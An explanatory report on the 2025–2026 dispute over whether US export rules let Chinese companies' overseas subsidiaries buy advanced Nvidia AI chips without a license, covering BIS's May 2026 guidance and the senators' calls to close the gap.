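# US senators' push to close the offshore Chinese AI chip loophole, June 2026

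## How US rules treated AI chip sales to Chinese companies abroad before May 2026

In June 2026 three US senators pressed the Commerce Department to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced AI chips through other countries. Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, wanted comprehensive guidance for chip sellers and testimony from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Kim and Jim Banks, a Republican, wanted a fix for chips that contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC make to order. Advanced AI chips are used to train and run AI models, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022 because it says they help China's military. The restriction is much less effective if a Chinese company can put the same chips in a data center abroad.

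All three senators sit on the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, where Warren is the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party). Under the Senate's standing rules, the committee handles export controls and export promotion. Its members also question nominees to run the agency that writes the controls.

### Licenses, and how they reach a chip made in Taiwan

An export license is the government's permission to ship a given item to a given buyer. For most goods with both civilian and military uses, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency headed by Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, decides which shipments need one. It does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A seller who needs a license applies to BIS, which can approve the application, attach conditions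 or refuse it. The regulations often include a "presumption of approval" or "presumption of denial", which indicates the likely decision. BIS's *Part 740* defines license exceptions as standing authorizations to ship, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a license.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover shipments out of the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers between two parties inside a foreign country. Those provisions alone would miss most AI chips, because companies like Nvidia design them in California and have them made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to a chip made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose key equipment is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on American tools, so in practice the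 EAR cover nearly every leading AI chip.

### What counts as an advanced AI chip

BIS draws the line with arithmetic. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that set the present limits, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because data sheets count each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the figure the manufacturer advertises. If the chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the resulting values.

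Nvidia's H100, the data center chip that much of the industry uses as a unit of computing power, has a TPP of roughly 15,800. Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros, and BIS counts only performance without it. Halving the figure gives about 990, and multiplying that by 16 gives the TPP.

A chip falls into export category 3A090.a, and is an "advanced AI chip" in the sense that matters here, if it meets either of two tests:

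- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more, where performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters.

The H100 passes the first test more than three times over. The density test exists because of what a clever designer would do next. Cut an H100 into quarters and each piece has a TPP of about 3,960, safely under 4,800, yet four of them wired together do much the same work. Each quarter also keeps the H100's density of about 19, though, so the second test catches it. BIS described this threshold as a way to "preempt future workarounds". (Chips that nobody designs or markets for data centers, such as those for gaming, escape category 3A090 altogether if their TPP is below 4,800.)

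A weaker category, 3A090.b, covers chips just under these limits, with middling performance or density. In 2025 the rules for .a and .b chips diverged, and the stronger .a chips ended up with the less clear rule.

### One buyer in Malaysia, three kinds of control

If a Chinese cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary wants to buy H100s for a data center in Malaysia, the kind of control that applies determines whether the seller needs a license.

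Destination controls depend on where the chips are going. The 2023 rule required a license to ship advanced AI chips to countries in the EAR's Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except some close partners that also appear on a list of more favored countries. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Malaysia is in none of these groups, so a sale there did not require a license based on destination alone.

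A headquarters-based control depends on who owns the buyer. From November 17, 2023, the same rule required a license to ship these chips to almost any other country if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The Malaysian subsidiary in our example therefore needed a license. It closely matches a case BIS itself cited, "a PRC-headquartered cloud or data server provider".

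An end-use control restricts goods based on what the buyer will do with them, and it normally applies only if the seller knows about the forbidden use. The 2023 rule covered items for a supercomputer in China or another D:5 country, and items for making chips at an advanced factory there. Chips that stay in a Malaysian data center fit neither description. BIS later put more emphasis on end use. Its May 2025 policy statement, summarized in Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), stressed the catch-all controls in part 744 of the EAR for chips used to train AI models. But a control that depends on the seller knowing about a forbidden purpose is weak against a cloud company, which rents computing power to customers with many different purposes.

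So the headquarters-based requirement was nearly the only restriction on sales to this buyer. No license exception offered an obvious way around it. The 2023 rule created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which let sellers ship certain chips to China or to Chinese-owned buyers, in some cases after giving BIS 25 days' notice, but it excluded 3A090.a chips designed or marketed for data centers.

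The law firm Baker McKenzie recalls that the license requirement raised questions from the start about whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent", which matters for joint ventures. The requirement also did not cover a Malaysian-owned data center that rented its chips to Chinese customers, because the company buying the chips had no Chinese parent. And it depended on the seller knowing who the buyer's parent was. Sellers could find a subsidiary's parent on the corporate register, but the requirement did little about front companies set up to hide the real buyer.

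### How the requirement moved in January 2025

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which replaced the mix of rules described above with a requirement that sellers get a license, or qualify for an exception, to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. BIS did this partly because Chinese companies had reportedly bought chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries not covered by the controls. The rule also put export controls on the most advanced AI models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work.

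The rule sorted the world into three tiers. Buyers in 18 partner countries and territories, among them Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, could generally go on buying without a license if they certified compliance with certain conditions. China and the other D:5 countries stayed under the strict rules they already had. Everyone else, Malaysia included, got a ration. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Washington think tank, puts it at around 50,000 H100-equivalent chips per country, with a separate allowance for small orders of up to about 1,700 and a vetting program for buyers who wanted more. (The second rule in that title, issued at about the same time, deals with the factories that make chips to order.)

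The headquarters-based requirement was originally in section 744.23 of the EAR, among the controls on end users and end uses. Once sellers needed a license to ship .a chips to any destination, a separate rule for Chinese-owned buyers in Malaysia was redundant for those chips. BIS therefore moved them from section 744.23 to a new worldwide requirement in section 742.6, a drafting change that matters for the later dispute. Baker McKenzie describes this as converting an end-user control into "a pure destination control". The weaker .b chips stayed in section 744.23, still subject to the headquarters test.

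The new paragraph can still be read in its original form in *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of the regulation. The June 8, 2026 version requires a license to send .a chips "to or within any destination worldwide" and has no clause about where the buyer or its parent is headquartered.

None of this would have caused trouble if BIS had enforced the rule. According to BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources*, the changes took legal effect on publication in January 2025, but companies had 120 days to comply with most of them. That made the compliance date May 15, 2025. By then the Trump administration was in office, and it strongly disliked the rule.

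### The announcement of May 13, 2025

Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department issued a press release, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said that BIS planned to publish a formal rescission and would issue a replacement "in the future", and that Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule in the meantime. Despite the headline, the regulation itself did not change that day. BIS objected that the rule would burden American companies and insult dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The press release did not mention the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned buyers.

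In the summer of 2025, it was unclear whether BIS would still enforce the license requirement for selling an H100 to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary. Section 744.23, which had held the headquarters-based requirement since 2023, now covered only the weaker .b chips. Section 742.6 did require a license for the H100, but the paragraph requiring it came from the Diffusion Rule and also covered an H100 going to a bank in Switzerland. The head of BIS had said that his officers would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

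Read literally, Kessler's instruction could have ended enforcement against Chinese-owned buyers abroad as well. The instruction, as the press release reports it, was not to enforce the rule, with no exceptions. Nothing in section 742.6 separates a Chinese-owned buyer in Malaysia from a Malaysian-owned one, so if BIS had stopped enforcing the paragraph against one, it was hard to find wording that kept it in force for the other. The result would have been perverse, with a license required for a middling chip but not for an H100. But regulations sometimes produce perverse results, and companies are entitled to rely on the text as written.

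The better reading, I would argue on the documents' behalf if they could not speak for themselves, is the narrower one.

 

(Correction: that last sentence slips into the first person and should read simply "The narrower reading is the better one.")

The destination control on China had moved into the same paragraph of section 742.6. If non-enforcement covered everything in that paragraph, it also covered the license requirement for shipping H100s directly to Beijing. BIS cannot have meant that, because in the same press release Kessler promised to keep the technology "out of the hands of our adversaries". If the older control on China survived, the same reasoning suggests that the older control on Chinese-owned buyers abroad did too. Baker McKenzie takes this view and describes the announcement as, in effect, a return to the 2023 requirement.

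Still, a seller had to infer all this. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) described the May 2025 policy as covering the Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements". The distinction depends on the word "new", which Kessler's reported instruction did not contain.

Lawyers who advise exporters treated the doubt as real. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) refers to "industry confusion" after the announcement, and Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* warns that the confusion made inadvertent violations possible. Both firms wrote after BIS had settled the question, and a warning about possible violations does not show how many chips were shipped.

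Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, noted that BIS had still not issued the promised replacement by June 5, 2026. They also reported that on May 12, 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, decided that the 2025 press release was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. BIS's policy of not enforcing the worldwide requirement therefore could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The auditor cannot make BIS enforce anything, and Rosenbaum and Levitt expected little practical change.

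From May 2025 until BIS publicly answered the question on May 31, 2026, it was unclear how US rules applied to finished AI chips sold to Chinese companies' units abroad.

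## The Commerce Department's guidance of May 31, 2026

BIS posted the guidance, which was about one page long, on a Sunday. Freifeld and Potkin reported for Reuters that it did so after an anonymous paper had circulated in Washington. "The floodgates have quietly opened", dated the Friday before, argued that Chinese companies could now buy the best American AI chips abroad without a license. BIS mentioned only that it had "received questions".

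### What BIS wrote

In the opening clause, BIS restated that a sale needs a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule covers a Kuala Lumpur branch of Tencent, the Chinese internet company, because the branch is part of a company headquartered in China. It also covers a Malaysian-registered subsidiary whose ultimate parent is Tencent. BIS did not define "ultimate parent company", so the old uncertainty about joint ventures remained.

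BIS listed chips (category 3A090), computers and components that contain them (4A090), and "related .z" items, which are products in other categories, such as encryption equipment, that contain a controlled chip. Covering products with chips inside matters commercially because buyers usually get AI chips already built into servers. Some readers were still unsure whether the .z items counted, and BIS confirmed on June 17 that they did.

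BIS then addressed whether it was still enforcing the November 2023 license requirement for .a chips when the Chinese-owned buyer was in a country that had needed no license before the AI Diffusion Rule. "The answer is yes", it wrote. It reasoned that the Diffusion Rule had only moved the requirement, and that the May 2025 policy covered only requirements the rule had newly imposed.

The result is that BIS enforces a single paragraph, section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), for some buyers and not for others. A seller could ship an H100 to a Swiss bank in Zurich without a license and expect no trouble, but needed one to ship the same chip to a Chinese bank's Zurich branch. (BIS has since tightened the rules for some destinations. In November 2026 it added a license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's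 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).)

The requirement is not quite the same as the old one. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) points out that section 742.6 lacks the "knowledge" condition of the 2023 version in section 744.23. Liability under section 742.6 is strict, so a seller can violate it without knowing who owns the buyer. This could decide the case against a server maker fooled by a front company.

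BIS was therefore enforcing the 2023 requirement on terms from 2025. If the non-enforcement policy covers whatever the Diffusion Rule added, it arguably should also cover the loss of the knowledge test. The guidance does not address this.

BIS also told exporters to keep applying for licenses unless one of the exceptions named in section 740.2(a)(9)(ii) is available. Those exceptions offered little for data center chips like the H100, because the one BIS created in 2023 for advanced chips excluded them. The document ends by referring readers to the procedures for license applications and for voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violations. The mention of self-disclosure is consistent with BIS believing that some past sales might have been illegal.

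### Chips already in data centers

The guidance makes a concession to "bona fide operators of data centers" who otherwise follow the EAR. It does not require them, "until further notice from BIS", to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing advanced computing items.

BIS might want this concession because without it some data centers might have had to switch off their servers. Suppose a server maker had shipped H100s to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary in late 2025 without a license. If BIS is right, that sale was a violation, and General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids anyone to buy, use, store, finance, transport or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. The people running the servers could perhaps have pleaded confusion about the rules before May 31, but that would be harder afterward. Hogan Lovells takes the concession to mean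 that carrying on as before would not breach the prohibition.

BIS did not include selling, transferring or lending an item in the relief, although General Prohibition Ten also covers those activities. In a Japanese-language client alert, Baker McKenzie (2026) noted that BIS had not defined "bona fide operator", a term that could cover several of the businesses involved in one data center. The firm advised operators to reassess their obligations whenever they take on new customers, add capacity or change their services. BIS offered no comparable relief to the companies that had sold the chips.

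The practical effect on keeping computing power from Chinese companies is large, though, because the guidance did not make their foreign units give up any chips they had acquired during the year of uncertainty.

### Whether the requirement had lapsed

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who worked on technology policy under Biden, argued on May 31 that the loophole had been real. In social media posts that Freifeld and Potkin quoted, he wrote that it had let Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a license, and called this "a HUGE problem". He added that the guidance left a second loophole open, for chips that foundries make to order. The legal argument is that Kessler's instruction, read literally, included the one paragraph that still held the requirement for .a chips.

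Others accepted at least part of this. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote that Commerce had "partially suspended" controls on sales to Chinese firms and then failed to clarify whether the license requirement still applied (FDD 2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, praised BIS for moving to "close this loophole", implying that one had existed.

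The argument also gets some support from a Government Accountability Office (GAO) decision. At Warren's request, GAO ruled on the May 2025 press release 19 days before the guidance. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) describes "a blanket non-enforcement policy" covering all parties otherwise subject to the Diffusion Rule. GAO listed the license requirement for advanced chips among the suspended obligations, citing the same paragraph BIS would soon rely on. Commerce had sent GAO its legal views in January 2026, and GAO's account of them includes no exception for Chinese-owned buyers.

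But GAO was deciding whether Commerce should have notified Congress, and nobody had asked it about Chinese subsidiaries. Its wording can also support the opposite reading. GAO wrote that the policy "effectively sets aside the AI Diffusion Rule's revisions to EAR". Without those revisions, the 2023 text remains, including the headquarters-based requirement.

BIS maintains that the license requirement never lapsed. Hawkins reported for Bloomberg on June 5, in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, that a BIS official said companies that had shipped to Chinese firms without a license had broken the law, even if they shipped before the guidance. In one sense this is plainly right, because Commerce never amended the regulation, and an instruction to enforcement officers does not repeal it. But by the same standard every unlicensed shipment to a Swiss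 bank was also illegal, so the practical question was which violations BIS had promised to ignore.

An Nvidia spokesperson told Al Jazeera (*US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*) that the guidance matched the company's existing practice of getting licenses for Chinese-headquartered customers. But a company official told Freifeld and Potkin that Commerce had imposed a license requirement on Nvidia directly, by letter. Nvidia's own shipments therefore did not depend on how anyone read section 742.6, which makes its response weaker evidence of how that section was understood.

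The doubt mattered for the companies that build and sell servers containing Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's spokesperson told Hawkins that these partners had always acted as though no loophole existed, and dismissed the matter as a "social media story". That may be true, but Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying it, and Hawkins reported no figures to support it.

According to Hawkins, Trump administration officials spent the week after the guidance arguing over what their policy had been for the past year. At least some believed that BIS's May 2025 decisions had made such sales legal until the guidance came out. BIS had twice drafted a replacement rule that would have made the question moot, but the administration had issued neither draft.

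The anonymous paper alleged that in spring 2026 BIS had given a company a "written advisory opinion" confirming that it needed no license to ship advanced chips to Chinese customers in most countries. The paper offered no evidence, and the BIS official told Hawkins that the claim was false. But when asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, the official replied that the agency was reviewing its records, which made the denial narrower than BIS's public position would suggest.

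### What a company could have concluded in May 2025

Much of the legal commentary on this question was written after BIS answered it. Crowell & Moring wrote in June 2026 that the requirement "remains in full force". *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that trade lawyers called the document more a clarification than a new restriction. Advice available to exporters before BIS answered is better evidence of what a company could reasonably have believed.

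Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) favored the narrower reading, saying that the worldwide license requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers was "likely" still in place. BIS said the same a year later. But the firm placed the requirement in section 744.23, which has a knowledge test, while BIS placed it in section 742.6, which does not. A client following the firm's advice would have known to apply for a license, but not that it could be liable for an honest mistake about the buyer's parent company.

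In its 2025 press release, BIS said that "these new requirements" would have stifled innovation, which suggests that it was targeting the requirements the Diffusion Rule had added. The same day, it published warnings about letting American chips train Chinese AI models and about diversion through third countries. It would have been strange for BIS to issue those warnings while making it legal for Alibaba to buy Blackwell servers in Malaysia. Some sellers evidently thought they still needed licenses, since Hawkins reports that companies kept applying for them to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba there.

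Hawkins writes that people in the field widely understood that BIS would keep enforcing its controls on the 45 countries restricted since 2023, but that BIS did not address whether those controls applied to any customers elsewhere. A seller who wanted to believe that a license was unnecessary could find support in a literal reading of the rules.

A careful company would have concluded that it probably still needed a license, and that there was enough doubt to justify asking BIS. Shipping without asking was risky. So BIS has the stronger legal argument, but it left one of its most important controls in doubt for a year when a one-page document was enough to settle the question.

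The gap lasted 383 days, from May 13, 2025 to May 31, 2026. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) puts it at 18 months, which cannot be right, since the same article dates its start to May 2025. The article also attributes to the guidance a quotation that does not appear in it. The 18-month figure may come partly from Warren. Reuters' *Senators Warren and Kim blast Trump for allowing AI chips* reports that on June 1 she criticized the administration for failing to update export controls "over the last year and a half". She was describing a longer failure that began before the non-enforcement policy, and even the full span from Trump's inauguration to the guidance was only a little over 16 months.

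### How many chips went through

Nobody has published a count of the chips. The most widely repeated estimate, "hundreds of thousands," comes from Freifeld and Potkin's report of May 31. They wrote that the number was unclear and attributed the estimate to one chip industry source "with deep supply-chain knowledge." They did not name the source or explain how the source arrived at the estimate.

Later coverage repeated the number without its caveats. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) credited it to the South China Morning Post instead of Reuters. The article also applied the figure to servers, although a single AI server often holds eight chips, and its headline presented the figure as a report's claim that Chinese-owned companies had acquired the chips.

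Even 200,000 chips would be four times the roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country like Malaysia, and a Blackwell chip is considerably more powerful than an H100. McGuire also thought that Chinese companies had been buying "very likely at scale", but he gave no numbers in the posts Reuters quoted. Five days later Hawkins reported that it was unclear whether any such sales had occurred, and that officials were looking into it. The evidence does not rule out either account.

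Tom's Hardware suggested that the loophole "could also explain" a 366% increase in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. The figure comes from its earlier article, *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, which compared Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in March 2024 (about $402 million) and March 2025 (about $1.87 billion).

March 2025 was two months before BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, so the loophole cannot have caused the increase. The customs heading also covers everything from laptops to AI servers, and the public data do not separate them, so the figure does not measure AI chip shipments. The heading for parts, which includes AI chips shipped on their own, totaled only $61 million that month.

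A second set of figures also predates the announcement, by one day. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), published on May 12, 2025, reported that Malaysia had imported $6.45 billion worth of graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. The two sets are also not independent, because TrendForce relied on a Taiwanese outlet that cited a pseudonymous X account, and the researcher Lennart Heim credited the same account when he drew attention to the rise in Taiwan's exports.

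The figures show that Malaysia was importing far more computing hardware than before while no one disputed that the headquarters-based requirement was in force. Buyers may have been stocking up before the Diffusion Rule's deadline, smugglers may have been routing hardware through Malaysia, and Malaysian-owned data centers may have been buying chips to rent to Chinese customers, which needed no license. Measuring the loophole itself would require data on sales after May 2025, sorted by the buyer's parent company, but customs data do not record who owns the buyer.

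### Beijing's response

China's Commerce Ministry responded on June 4, when its spokesperson, He Yongqian, accused the United States of abusing export controls in the name of national security and harming the legitimate interests of Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *China Says US Harms Global Semiconductor Supply Chain Stability* (2026) adds that the spokesperson urged Washington to correct its practices. Hawkins saw the remarks as restating China's long-held opposition to American chip controls.

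## The Warren and Kim statement of June 1

Warren and Kim responded to the guidance the next day with a three-sentence statement. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure to Close AI Chip*, they accused the Trump administration of a "failure to update export control regulations over the last year and a half". They wrote that this failure "may have inadvertently allowed" the most advanced American AI chips to reach companies headquartered in China, potentially strengthening China's military. They wanted Commerce to issue "clear and comprehensive guidance", which they said could close the loophole that same day, and Lutnick to testify before the Senate Banking Committee about his "reckless mismanagement" of BIS.

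Reuters' first report, *Sen. Warren calls for Trump to close "loophole" allowing AI chips* (Alper, 2026), mentioned only Warren. In a later version, Alper added Kim and quoted the accusation and the demand for testimony, but not the call for guidance. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to either request for comment.

### What guidance was missing

The senators' call for guidance is puzzling, because BIS had posted guidance the day before. They knew this, since their statement began with what the administration "revealed" on Sunday afternoon. They still accused Commerce of "standing by" and did not say what gap they thought remained.

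Warren and Kim may have been thinking of chips that foundries such as TSMC make to order, the second loophole McGuire had pointed out on May 31. Michael West Media's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (2026) reported his warning on June 1. In a July 17 letter to Kessler, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren wrote that the guidance had "closed a different loophole" and left the foundry loophole open. On June 1, however, she and Kim did not mention foundries or TSMC. They described a single loophole that let chips reach companies headquartered in China, which sounds more like the one BIS had just addressed.

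Another possibility is that the senators may have found BIS's one-page guidance too thin. It did not define "ultimate parent company", and BIS had to publish answers to frequently asked questions on June 17, so the guidance had evidently left some questions open. But the senators listed no omissions. Someone may simply have drafted the sentence before reading the guidance closely, and nobody removed it.

 

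The foundry reading seems the most likely. McGuire's warning was already public, and both senators took up the foundry problem within seven weeks, Kim as early as June 8. But the evidence for this reading comes more from their later letters than from the statement, which did not make clear what Commerce should write to comply.

The demand for testimony was clearer, but not new. Alper had reported on December 11, 2025 that Warren wanted Lutnick and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify about a different decision on chip sales. On June 8 she asked the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, for a hearing with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Her letter, also published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), listed export controls last of four AI topics, after electricity bills, cybersecurity and data center debt. The committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick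 on December 3, 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* (2026).

### How the accusation holds up

The evidence supports "inadvertently". In January 2026 BIS eased its policy on selling an older Nvidia chip, the H200, to customers in China. The same rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), kept a presumption of denial for licenses to sell to Chinese-owned buyers in other countries. BIS would be unlikely to keep that presumption if it meant to let those buyers have chips freely. The administration had also said publicly that Blackwell chips should not go to China, according to Senate Banking Committee testimony by David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*).

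The anonymous paper, however, alleged that BIS told a company in spring 2026 that it needed no license. BIS denied this. If the allegation is true, at least some officials knew about the gap before May 31.

"Over the last year and a half" refers to the failure to update regulations. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* called the gap itself "year-old". The criticism is only partly right, because the January rule did update the regulations, including section 742.6, which contained the disputed license requirement. But BIS had not issued the replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule that it promised in May 2025. The January rule arguably makes the criticism stronger, since BIS revised the relevant section and wrote about Chinese-owned buyers abroad without saying whether it was enforcing the requirement for them.

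The military claim has the least support. The senators first wrote that the chips were "potentially" helping China's military, then wrote without qualification that US technology "flows to the Chinese military".

There is good evidence for the second version if it is about American chips in general. On the same day, the corporate data company WireScreen announced an analysis of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists every major branch of the People's Liberation Army among the buyers. Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from China in October 2022, appears in 177 records, and the H100 appears in 58.

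WireScreen describes military buyers getting chips through Chinese suppliers, including distributors and shell companies. It does not show Chinese companies' overseas units buying chips through the gap and passing the chips or their computing power to the military. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, has evidence from the relevant period. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions, most of them with ties to the government and the defense industry, bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. That is a tiny amount by the standards of AI data centers, and these chips also came through intermediaries.

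The chips could plausibly help China's military indirectly. In January 2026, Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick that Nvidia had helped the Chinese company DeepSeek improve AI models that China's military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). A Chinese company could train such a model in Malaysia as well as in China, but it was unclear in June whether any chips had been sold through the loophole. Warren was more careful in her June 8 letter, writing that chips may have reached "companies with ties to China's military".

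### Six months of letters to Commerce

The statement followed a series of complaints about chip exports, beginning with the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 but faster memory. On December 3, 2025, while the administration was considering whether to allow sales to China, Warren and Kim wrote to Lutnick, urging him to limit exports of Nvidia's advanced chips to the country. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), they warned that the H200 could help China's military and surveillance programs, and that sales to China would take scarce chips from American startups, universities and national labs.

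Five days later Trump announced he would allow the sales, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. He had concluded that the risk was lower because Huawei already offered comparable AI systems, a person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg (*Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains*, 2025).

On December 12 Warren, Kim and five other Democratic senators sent Lutnick twelve questions, with answers due in a week. They asked how many H200s Commerce would approve, what law allowed the 25% fee and whether DeepSeek could get a license, according to the letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025). Ten days later Warren and Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked to see all H200 license applications from Chinese companies and to be told of any approval within 48 hours, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers want disclosure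 of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*.

The January rule answered some of these questions indirectly. BIS would now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they were already on sale in the United States. Exporters had to certify that:

- sales to China would not delay orders from American customers,
- shipments to China and Macau would be no more than half of what they shipped to customers in the United States,
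- an independent American laboratory would test the chips, and
- the buyer would screen its own customers, including those using the chips remotely.

The day before the rule took effect, the White House also announced a 25% tariff on imported chips of this class, exempting those for uses such as American data centers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that Trump linked the tariff to his plan to take a share of H200 revenue. The tariff came under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which suggests a legal basis for the fee.

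The new policy treated Chinese companies' foreign units more strictly than the companies themselves. BIS would consider a Beijing company's application for H200s on its merits, but Morgan Lewis points out that the company's subsidiary in Singapore would still face a presumption of denial.

Lutnick gave a partial answer about quantities on April 22, 2026, before a different Senate panel. He testified that Commerce had licensed H200 exports but that none had shipped, because Beijing had not allowed the sale, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026). Coons, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on May 5 that this seemed to contradict Huang, who had said in March that Nvidia had approval from both governments. Coons also asked how many chips Commerce had licensed. In March, officials had been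 considering a cap of 75,000 H200s per Chinese company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026).

The next letter was bipartisan and dealt with smuggling. In March the Justice Department indicted three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, for allegedly conspiring to send China about $510 million in servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Banks and Warren then asked Lutnick to pause and review all active licenses for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia. They also wanted auditable commitments from future buyers in the region and an inquiry into whether Nvidia's leaders had misled officials by denying that diversion was happening. In the letter, dated March 23 and released the next day by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they wrote that the alleged diversion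 "was not a gap in the rules". Prosecutors alleged that front companies were used to hide the real buyers, which was already illegal.

According to Tom's Hardware, Commerce responded that H200 sales to China "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Kessler had used nearly the same words in a January BIS press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The response did not address the senators' request about Southeast Asia. Feith testified in June that Commerce had taken some steps against smuggling there, but had apparently blacklisted no new companies and opened no known major investigations, even after the indictment.

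Banks wrote to Kessler on his own on May 6, in a much friendlier tone (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). He praised the administration for bringing technologists into government and asked for a staff briefing on BIS's outdated software and data. His main example was Huawei, which used another company, Sophgo, to get millions of chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) from TSMC. BIS learned of this only after a firm that takes chips apart alerted TSMC, which then told BIS. Banks asked whether BIS would hire such firms itself. Because he asked for a staff briefing, any answer may have been private.

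In their June 1 statement, Warren and Kim added a different kind of accusation, that Commerce might have let the chips out by mistake. The H200 sales, by contrast, were a deliberate policy, and the Supermicro case concerned people accused of breaking the rules.

### Moolenaar's praise for the same guidance

Moolenaar, the House Republican who had praised the guidance, explained why in a June 2 statement published by the House Select Committee on China (2026). He argued that Chinese companies are subject to China's national security laws wherever they operate, so a foreign subsidiary should never get advanced chips that its parent cannot legally buy. He added that his SCALE Act would complement the guidance.

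Warren and Kim wanted the same policy as Moolenaar, but he was judging what BIS did on May 31, while they were judging the year before it. He credited the administration with closing the loophole and did not mention who had opened it. They saw BIS's need to issue the guidance as evidence of mismanagement. Both views assume there was a loophole, which BIS denied.

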